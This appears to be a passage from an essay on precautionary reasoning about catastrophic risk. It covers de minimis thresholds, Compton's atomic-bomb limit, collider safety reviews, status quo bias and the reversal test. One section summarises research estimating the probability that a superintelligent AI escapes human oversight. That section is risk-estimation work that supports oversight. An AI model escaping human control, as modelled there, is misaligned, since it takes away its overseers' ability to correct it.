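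The reply is less simple for individuals. Even if the danger from AI is large, one person's donation or career will probably make no difference to it. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. The chance that one vote will decide a national election may be one in many millions, but few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. The comparison holds if the individual's chance of reducing the danger is about that size. A government that could stop a dangerous project has a much larger chance of making a difference, so the objection hardly applies to it.

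But a person who gives this reply no longer needs the ruin argument. If AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with finite stakes justifies very expensive precautions. The ruin argument is distinctive because it is supposed to apply however small the probability is. This reply depends on the probability being large, so it gives no reason for precaution to someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion.

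## How small a chance of global catastrophe may be ignored?

Few people would let a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster affect a decision. A de minimis threshold makes this habit a rule by setting a probability below which people may ignore a risk. Such a threshold would help defend the ruin argument against the charges that it proves too much and is fanatical, but someone has to decide where to set it.

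Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it, and in Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligent AI, large benefits can justify some risk of extinction. In both cases the risk still counts against the choice, whereas a de minimis risk is left out of the comparison.

### One in a million

American regulators often use thresholds like this, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) gives several examples. The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't require anyone to clean up an inactive waste site if exposure to it adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same figure to some carcinogenic food additives, based on the risk to someone who consumes more of the additive than 90% of people do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal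 amounts to a yearly chance of about one in two million that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby.

The public may agree with the regulators' one-in-a-million limit. Finkel and Johnson asked people about risks too small to matter, and the answers support that limit, according to *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024).

Adler doubts that these cutoffs have a moral basis. An ideally rational official would not need one, since she could give every risk its proper weight, however small. Real officials have limited time, so a cutoff might be a useful shortcut, but he thinks nobody has worked out which shortcuts save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause. He also thinks some cutoff is unavoidable, because infinitely many curves could describe how a dose of poison relates to its effects, and no analyst can consider them all.

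The regulators' figures are for one person's risk, often that of someone unusually exposed. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is a much larger matter:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

A one-in-a-million limit on the risk of fatal cancer seems tolerable at a waste site because few people live near one. But if all 8 billion people in the world breathed a pollutant that carried this risk, about 8,000 of them would die, and no regulator would ignore a factory that was sure to kill that many. Even so, the pollutant would leave nearly everyone else alive, whereas a global catastrophe with the same chance of happening would almost certainly not occur but might leave no survivors if it did.

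One remedy is to lower the limit as the number of people at risk rises. If the aim is to keep expected deaths below one, the limit for a catastrophe that would kill everyone is about one in 8 billion.

### A million small risks

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a theory of how people should choose shouldn't include a probability threshold below which risks may be ignored, wherever it is set. They start from Martin Peterson's earlier criticisms of ways to set one. A fixed number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why a risk of one in a million is negligible and a risk of 1.00001 in a million isn't.

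Another proposal is to ignore harm that nobody could detect. Peterson answers this with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which several chemicals each add half a percentage point to the risk of death. Among 1,000 people, that is five extra deaths. If hardly anyone would otherwise have died of the same cause, investigators can identify the victims. If 100 people would have died of it anyway, investigators can't distinguish the five extra deaths from random variation, even though the chemical still caused them.

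Peterson's own solution is a vague limit, with no sharp line between risks that are clearly negligible and risks that clearly aren't. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit must depend on the context. Peterson thought everyone would ignore a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, but in a population of 10^20 people that risk would kill about 100 million.

Once the limit depends on the context, someone has to decide how much the context includes. Suppose a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, and a risk that small is negligible for any one of them. The chance that at least one of them dies is:

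1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Officials who are each responsible for one small district can all ignore the risk, but an official responsible for all million people can't, because a death is more likely than not. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that applying a threshold locally can mean treating a nearly certain death as negligible. Applying it globally requires officials to consider the whole population over time, along with every other risk that people are likely to add. Nobody has that information, and a rule meant to save effort would then save none. Stefánsson's limit on total risk has much the same problem.

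A global catastrophe affects everyone, so dividing people into districts can't hide the risk. But officials can still divide the risk by project. If a million experiments each carry a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, the chance that humanity survives them all is only 37%.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to ignoring small risks completely. In their example, a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold for ignoring it, the committee has to rank the paints equally, even though one is safer. A threshold can also lead people to skip a precaution that costs almost nothing.

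### Knowing enough to ignore a risk

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Most of the debate has been about probabilities, but they also consider approaches to risk that emphasize uncertainty. This emphasis suggests a knowledge threshold, so that people may ignore a low probability only if they know enough to trust it.

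The same probability can rest on different amounts of knowledge. Someone may give heads a 50% chance because long testing has shown that a coin is fair, or because she knows that it has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Likewise, an estimate of one in a million could come from decades of data or from a guess.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* by clarifying their argument that the principle causes problems whether people apply it locally or globally. Better knowledge doesn't seem to solve these problems. Even if we knew for certain that each of the million people faced a risk of exactly one in a million, the chance of a death would still be 63%. A knowledge threshold is a sensible extra safeguard against relying on guesses, but it doesn't stop small risks from adding up.

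### Abnormal rather than improbable

Martin Smith's theory tests whether an outcome would be abnormal rather than how improbable it is. People may ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A death on a short drive to the shops would need one, such as a brake failure, but a particular ticket winning a fair lottery would not, however long the odds. So a driver may ignore the risk of a fatal crash, but someone who runs a lottery in which the holder of one ticket dies may never ignore that death, even with a billion tickets.

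Smith's test avoids some problems with adding up probabilities. Suppose a wall has a one-in-20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown asbestos, and risks below one in 15,000 may be ignored. Someone who considers the two kinds separately can ignore both, but someone who considers asbestos in general can't, because the combined chance is above the threshold. Abnormality doesn't add up like this, since finding one kind or the other needs exactly as much explanation as finding the kind that needs less.

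Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers several objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. For cases like the playground paint, he suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties, so the committee would choose the safer paint. Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are abnormal but too dangerous to ignore. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high reading in one building would call for explanation if thorough tests had found the building safe, but not if we knew only that levels are low on average.

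Lundgren and Stefánsson disagree with Smith most directly about disasters. They think people should never ignore the most extreme risks. Smith takes an example from Balfour, in which a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so the shopper is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the added risk and compare prices.

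He is surely right about the groceries, but his test has a worse problem when people repeat a risk. Abnormality doesn't add up, so a catastrophe in at least one of a million experiments is no less abnormal than the least abnormal of the individual catastrophes. If each would be abnormal enough to ignore, people could ignore them all, even with a 63% chance that one of the experiments ends humanity. Smith's theory doesn't require people to ignore this danger, because it also allows them to use ordinary expected utility, but a rule for preventing ruin should at least forbid them to ignore it.

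His test is more useful for telling familiar activities from new ones. People know so much about driving that a catastrophe from an ordinary drive would need a special explanation. The failure of a new technology they know very little about may not need one.

### Rounding down to zero

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, defends ignoring small probabilities on the grounds that people can't measure them. It compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimeters, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimeters wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If the evidence can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, people may be entitled to treat that chance as zero.

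Tying the threshold to the precision of the evidence makes it less arbitrary. Otherwise, people tend to work backward from their intuitions. The philosopher Bradley Monton would pay $50 to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. Someone willing to pay only $20 would have a threshold about a billion times higher.

Rounding small chances down to zero can still be disastrous when people know the odds. Suppose an asteroid is about to end all life, and people could build a billion missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. Together, the missiles would have a 63% chance of success. But if everyone rounds one in a billion down to zero, nobody builds a missile.

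Rethink Priorities' argument is about cases where the odds are unclear. Suppose a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. The organization admits that treating the chance as zero still "seems reckless", because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the world. It suggests choosing a higher figure from the range as a precaution. It finds rounding down more acceptable when the dangers on both sides are comparable, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth.

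Rounding small probabilities down to zero does little to justify ignoring a danger like runaway warming, which has a known mechanism and no equally credible opposing danger. It is most useful for dismissing the fanciful threats that Rendall's test already excludes.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the acceptable chance of a man-made global catastrophe comes from the American project to build the atomic bomb. Physicists there wondered whether the heat of an explosion might start a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million,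 but calculations put it slightly lower.

The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so a risk at Compton's limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending mankind. Taken literally, that statement rules out any risk, as the ruin argument does, and contradicts the limit he gave her.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, denied that there had ever been such a probability. He wrote in the 1970s that ignition was "simply impossible". Three of the project's scientists explained in a 1946 report that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it.

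Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that no one could calculate the figure of three in a million from this analysis. When Kent, a physicist, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up on the spot. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that he thought a risk of that size just about acceptable in wartime.

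The number also differs between accounts. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and a recent paper on AI as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. The reported number is weak evidence of what Compton believed and no evidence that the limit was a good one.

### The collider reviews

Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some worried that the collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange" matter. A negatively charged strangelet, if one could exist, might absorb ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth.

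Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think it wasn't real, but they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. Busza and colleagues used the fact that the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode. From these facts they calculated upper bounds on the risk, which Kent converts into expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive:

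| Calculation | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | about 0.1 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues said their result meant that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the other review, by Busza and colleagues, described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They removed such remarks after Kent criticized them, and no longer said what level of risk would be acceptable.

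Kent argues that Brookhaven would never have received permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If so, a bound that allows 120 expected deaths isn't reassuring enough by itself. The leader of the panel behind the second review called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But people who buy insurance pay more than their average loss to avoid a large one, and by the same reasoning, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as a certainty of killing the expected number.

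This criticism is fair, but it applies only to the upper bounds, which aren't estimates of the risk. Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. Busza and colleagues thought the theory alone was convincing enough.

### How low should the limit be?

Kent calculates a limit from British policy on radioactive waste. Operators of a disposal site have to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million per year, and such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. If one in a million is the limit for killing about five people, the limit for killing 6 billion should be about a billion times lower, or one in 10^15 per year.

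He then considers future people. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived 100 years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. That lowers the limit to one in 10^22 per year.

A more lenient proposal is to accept any new risk that is smaller than the natural risks people can't avoid. Kent thinks the greatest known natural risk of extinction that people can estimate reasonably well is a large asteroid impact. The limits compare as follows:

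| Basis for the limit | Highest chance allowed | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Large asteroid impacts | 1 in 100 million per year | 80 per year |
| Less than one expected death | 1 in 8 billion, once | 1 |
| Radioactive waste policy | 1 in 10^15 per year | 1 every 125,000 years |
| The same, counting future people | 1 in 10^22 per year | 1 every 1.25 trillion years |

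Dar and colleagues' main bound, two in a billion per year, passes the asteroid test but is about two million times higher than Kent's stricter limits allow, even without counting future people. The asteroid test has some appeal because people already live with that risk, but natural risks aren't always negligible (radon is one example), and nobody chooses the risk from asteroids. The test would also allow every new project the same risk, so a hundred projects that each just passed would together be a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids.

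One could object, conversely, that Kent's limits would stop far more than colliders. Kent thinks this worry is premature until someone identifies activities that couldn't meet the limits, and he expects that more research before the collider started could have greatly lowered the bounds on its risk. He concedes that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, which could offset a tiny risk. But an official who makes that comparison is deciding that the risk is worth taking rather than ignoring it.

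### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A limit of one in 10^15 is useful only if someone can show that a technology meets it. Scientists often dismiss an idea that has a 1% chance of being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that when a global catastrophe is possible, this habit is dangerous and even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible.

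Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at *r* if the argument is sound. Let *f* be the chance that it contains a serious flaw, and *s* the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is:

(1 − *f*) × *r* + *f* × *s*

If *r* is one in a billion and *f* and *s* are both one in 1,000, the possible flaw contributes a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times *r*, so calculating a smaller *r* would hardly change the total. Getting the total below one in 10^15 with the same *s* would require the chance of a serious flaw to be less than one in a trillion, and no group of scientists is that reliable.

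In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson describe a puzzle about combining a risk estimate with the chance that it is right. If someone puts a risk at one in a billion but is only half sure of the estimate, multiplying the two numbers gives one in two billion, so doubt makes the danger look smaller. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen proposes calculating the chance that the activity is safe instead, so that doubt makes it look less safe. Carter and Peterson agree that this gives the right result but think he has no principled reason for it.

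The formula above gives a reason. Multiplying the two numbers leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong, and when an estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower. But using the formula requires a value for *s*, and people rarely have much evidence about what would happen if their own theory failed.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how hard it is to be certain even when the physics is well understood. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that atomic bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or sea, a weaker claim than his later "impossible". The 1946 report also left open a remote possibility that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than assumed.

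A second argument helps if it could fail only for different reasons than the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Moon's survival seems to provide such a check on the theory of strangelets, but Kent points out that the calculations from the Moon also rely on theoretical assumptions, so one mistake might undermine both arguments.

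A strict numerical limit is therefore not enough on its own. Kent also recommends agreeing on acceptable limits ahead of time, doing the safety research well before an experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. Those steps would make a safety argument more trustworthy, even if nobody could say exactly how much.

### A Compton constant for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues call the chance that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They want to calculate how likely oversight is to fail when a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which then helps to supervise a still stronger one. The Compton constant is an estimate of risk and doesn't set a limit on how much risk people should accept. But Engels and colleagues think better estimates would matter for policy, as Compton's estimate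 reportedly did for the bomb test.

They also apply the formula for repeated exposures to this danger. If control can fail with probability *p* once in every period of length τ, the chance of still having control after a time *t* is:

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

With one such occasion a month, the chance of losing control within a century is about 0.4% if *p* is three in a million, but losing control is almost certain if *p* is 1%. The paper therefore calls for estimating both *p* and how often such occasions arise, and notes that good policy and system design might make them much rarer.

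Nobody can yet calculate *p* nearly this precisely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and calls for research to quantify how well the most promising methods of control would work. Physicists could check their theory against billions of years of cosmic rays, but superintelligent AI has no such natural record.

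The choice among the limits makes little difference to someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, which is more than 10,000 times Compton's reported limit. It matters more to someone who thinks the danger is negligible. To conclude that the risk is below even Compton's limit, she would have to be almost certain that her reasons for confidence were sound, and the disagreement among experts makes such certainty hard to justify.

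## Does precaution only defend the status quo?

Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, yet governments have used the principle for decades, and its supporters believe it tells them what to do. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mostly notice the risks of change. If he is right, precaution may be little more than a preference for the way things are.

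### The risks people notice

People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and they usually measure both from their present situation. Psychologists call this loss aversion. The harm a new technology might do therefore feels like a loss, while the benefits a government ban prevents feel only like missed gains. Sunstein thinks this is why many people give more weight to the possible harms of cloning for medical research than to the treatments it might lead to.

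People also judge a risk by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. They rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and buy less as their memories fade. In Sunstein's arsenic case, everyone knows arsenic is a poison, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that a stricter limit might drive some people to worse water.

When a harm is frightening enough, people may hardly consider its probability at all. Sunstein reports an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine a study that might cost them $20 or give them a short, painful electric shock. The median amounts they would pay to avoid taking part were:

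| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing $20** | $1 | $18 |
| **Electric shock** | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock was 99 times higher in the second column, but people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

Sunstein also says that people look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it, and that they believe nature is basically benign. But he points out that tobacco is natural and kills 400,000 Americans a year, and that sunlight causes skin cancer.

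This is a plausible account of how people use the principle, but it doesn't show that they are wrong in any particular case. Someone can fear a danger for bad reasons even when there are good reasons to fear it. Sunstein accepts this, and says the facts seem to justify aggressive controls on greenhouse gases.

### Keeping what one has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the classic experiments on attachment to the status quo, which they reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year business students, without paying them for their answers. One question asked the students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among four investments. In other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and they told students that switching would cost almost nothing.

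When all four options were new, 32% of the students chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the great-uncle already owned the bonds, and fell to 21% when he owned something else. Across the questions with four options, 17 of the 24 options followed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that a bias of this size would turn a tied election into a 59% to 41% victory for the incumbent, though they offer this only as an illustration.

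In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. All of them got the same figures on how much water each side needed, but the previous commissioner's decision varied. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if he had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found the bias when people divided a road safety budget, chose investments or chose between jobs, but little sign of it when people chose the color of a car. They suggest this is because changing the color costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. Someone thinking of changing jobs may worry about the move and about disliking the new place, even if the question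 doesn't mention either. If so, these experiments partly measure ordinary caution about the unknown, which isn't obviously a mistake.

### Reluctance to vaccinate

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children, and people were asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov 1994) reports that most people's limit was well below 9, and that the average among these reluctant people was about 5. A parent with that average limit would turn down a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000 and leave the child with the higher risk from the flu.

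Some people would accept no risk at all from a childhood vaccine, and this rule leaves the child in more danger than the vaccine would. Strict precaution applies the same rule to new technologies.

Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. It became much weaker when they told people that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2000), a reprint of the study in a book that Sunstein edited, also reports that people became more reluctant when told that the vaccine was especially dangerous to one group of children, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. Hearing that the flu was especially dangerous to one group made no difference.

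Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so a bias toward the status quo is easy to confuse with a bias toward inaction. In an experiment by Ritov and Baron, people who were told that things would change unless somebody acted tended to favor the change. Some of what looks like a preference for the status quo may therefore be reluctance to be the one who causes harm, though Schweitzer found a separate bias toward the status quo as well.

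The evidence about real vaccination is mixed. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues linked the bias to refusing the whooping cough vaccine, but their sample was 103 readers of a magazine that had published articles on both sides of the question. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found no convincing evidence that a general omission bias matters in vaccination decisions. Other critics reported the opposite bias, toward action, and Baron and Ritov responded in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. The evidence for the moral judgment behind the bias is stronger. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2020 replication of an earlier experiment. The 313 participants in the replication judged people who did harm by acting as more immoral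 than people who let the same harm happen.

### The reversal test

It is hard to tell whether someone opposes a change because of status quo bias or for good reasons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check. Suppose scientists could safely and cheaply raise everyone's intelligence. Many people think this would turn out badly, because smarter people might get bored more easily, invent worse weapons or oppress anyone left out. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Almost all would presumably say no.

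People who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence have to believe that it is at a local optimum, a level where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could have had many different values, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Under the reversal test, anyone who opposes a change in both directions has to explain why the present value is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

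People who oppose changing something in either direction can sometimes justify keeping it as it is. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, for example. Bostrom and Ord don't think this argument applies to intelligence, because evolution adapted the brain to conditions that no longer exist, such as scarce food and childbirth without surgery. Someone can also reasonably oppose making everyone four inches taller without wanting people to be shorter, because the change would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and cars for no clear benefit.

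They designed a second version, the double reversal test, to take these transition costs into account. Imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to stop this. If it is good to let people become smarter in this way, it seems good to use the therapy even if there was never any poison.

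This is a persuasive argument about intelligence, but it assumes that the therapy is safe. In a dispute about ruin, safety is usually what people disagree about.

### Is AI advancing at the right speed?

Bostrom and Ord's paper is about human enhancement, but the test also applies to the speed of AI development, which could go up or down. Someone who opposes faster progress should ask whether slower progress would be better.

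People who want to slow or pause AI pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test because they don't think the present speed is best. Bostrom and Ord say much the same of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement but also seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. A strict believer in the ruin argument who thinks AI could end humanity wants development to stop until someone shows it is safe, which is far from the status quo.

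The test is more awkward for someone who would oppose both a subsidy to speed up AI research and a law to slow it down. The present speed depends on the supply of chips, investors' money and competition between companies. Nobody chose it as the safest speed for humanity. Some middle speed might be best, because researchers need both powerful systems to study and time to study them, but this doesn't explain why the best speed would be today's. Opponents of regulation who think any slowdown would be a disaster, but see no need for governments to speed things up, have to explain this too.

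It isn't even clear what the status quo is. If progress is accelerating, keeping the present speed would mean holding it back.

The double reversal test doesn't settle much about the pace of AI progress. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and AI progress slows by half. Should governments pay to restore the old speed? If so, should they hold progress back when the factories reopen? Someone who says yes and then no has a reason to favor faster progress today. But someone who fears extinction would regret the earthquake and still not want the old speed restored. The poison example works because nearly everyone gives the same answers, whereas people's answers about AI depend on how dangerous they already think it is.

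Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It is therefore more useful for judging a slightly faster year of research than a jump to superintelligence.

### Good reasons to stay put

The expense and disruption of a change can be reason enough not to make it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system. Few people doubt that it is better than American units, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch.

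A stronger reason for caution about ruin is that some changes can't be undone, which is also why Sunstein supported paying to keep options open. Someone can oppose going faster without believing that the present speed is ideal, because it may be a reasonable speed for learning more. But the same reasoning may also support slowing down.

Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone doesn't justify the status quo, because the surprises could be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could never have foreseen literature or music. Uncertainty favors the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are greater than the expected gains. An ordinary argument about the size and likelihood of extinction can meet this fair standard. But anyone making that argument must also count the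 other dangers that a change might reduce, and Bostrom and Ord think greater intelligence would reduce several.

Some philosophers and economists defend a preference for the status quo more directly. Xiao and colleagues list among them the philosopher Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2015 that people can rationally favor valuable things that already exist, even over slightly better replacements. His argument suggests another explanation for one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's examples, in which the West German government had to move a small town to mine the coal beneath it. Planners suggested scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one very like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient, but the townspeople may simply have valued their town.

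Nebel's view gives people another reason to protect humanity, because humanity already exists and has great value. But it doesn't help them identify which technologies threaten humanity, and it is also a reason to protect old streets, so it is hardly a special defense of precaution against ruin.

### Nature's track record

Sunstein says people wrongly believe that nature is benign, whereas Taleb and colleagues treat its long survival as statistical evidence. They disagree less than they seem to, because Taleb and colleagues' claim is about the planet as a whole, which has survived trillions of natural variations. Sunburn and lung cancer harm one person at a time, so Taleb and colleagues count them as local.

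They explain this record by arguing that changes in nature are small and start in one place, so the harmful ones usually die out before they spread, as in traditional plant breeding. They think that putting a fish gene into a tomato and planting the result everywhere skips this process. They compare this to diseases that jump from animals to people. A germ that has evolved alongside one species tends to become less deadly to it, because a host that dies quickly can't infect others. HIV and bird flu had no such history with humans.

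The record is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that life as a whole survives, but mass extinctions have wiped out many individual species. Our own species is about 300,000 years old. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 100,000 per year, we would have had about a 5% chance of surviving this long, so our survival can't rule out much smaller risks. There is also a selection effect, because people can only look back from a planet where life has survived. They would find a long record of survival even if life had died out on most of the planets where it began.

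The record supports nature rather than the status quo, because power grids, air travel and synthetic fertilizer are far too recent to benefit from it.

Taleb and colleagues also answer the charge of bias by arguing that experiments on small probabilities leave out the size of the consequences. Someone who seems to exaggerate a rare danger in a laboratory may be responding sensibly to how bad such dangers are outside it. This is a good reason not to treat a fear of extinction like a mistake about losing $20. But it doesn't explain the electric shock experiment, where the shock was equally painful at both probabilities. Ignoring the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance would make sense only if the harm were infinite, which a short shock isn't.

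### Would a rule limited to ruin pass?

A rule limited to ruin easily passes the reversal test if the parameter being changed is the chance of ruin. The rule's defenders want that chance lower than it is now, and nobody thinks it should be higher.

The test is harder to pass when it is applied to the use of technology, because the opposite of adopting a new technology is giving up an old one. Someone who refuses a new technology over a tiny chance of ruin, but keeps an old one with the same chance, is treating newness as a danger. Taleb and colleagues do well on the cases they discuss most, where they argue against the status quo. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which were already common when they wrote, and emissions cuts that would change nearly every industry.

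They do less well on travel. They write that connecting the world spreads disease and invasive species, and that the risk of extinction rises "dramatically and nonlinearly" as connections increase. If no benefit can make up for a chance of ruin, governments should ground most of the world's aircraft. The 2014 paper instead draws its policy conclusions about crops and nuclear energy. Three of its authors did urge governments to restrict travel when the new coronavirus appeared in January 2020, but only in response to that outbreak. Permanent limits would presumably reduce the danger further. Most people would reject them because flying is useful, but that isn't a valid reason under a strict rule against ruin. To pass the test, the rule's defenders would have to be as hard on aircraft as on modified crops, or admit that benefits count in both cases.

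## Do the proactionary principle and permissionless innovation do better?

Several critics of precaution have proposed alternative rules that include a technology's benefits from the start. The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle, a rule for protecting the freedom to innovate and counting the losses from restricting it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defends permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technologies by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Thierer drew on an older argument by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that people become safer by making mistakes.

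### Learning from errors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", an article Wildavsky had just published. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, replied that "without error there is no learning". The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Pioneers suffer from the faults, engineers fix them, and later users get something better. If nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, people make fewer mistakes to learn from and more faults remain. He thought such a rule would have stopped the development of the steam engine.

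In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky compared anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (recovering from them after they appear). He thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation. Recovery takes spare resources, so he held that "richer is safer". *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about the book, repeats his example of two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the next year. In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman agrees that wealth makes people safer on average, but not that every increase in wealth does. He notes that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada.

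According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and also know what to do about it:

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **They can predict the danger** | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| **They can't predict the danger** | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about the bottom right corner. They want the most caution where people understand little and ruin is possible. Wildavsky's advice is good for surprises that leave most of a society intact, because spare money, doctors and engineers are useful against almost anything, but it assumes that some of them will be left.

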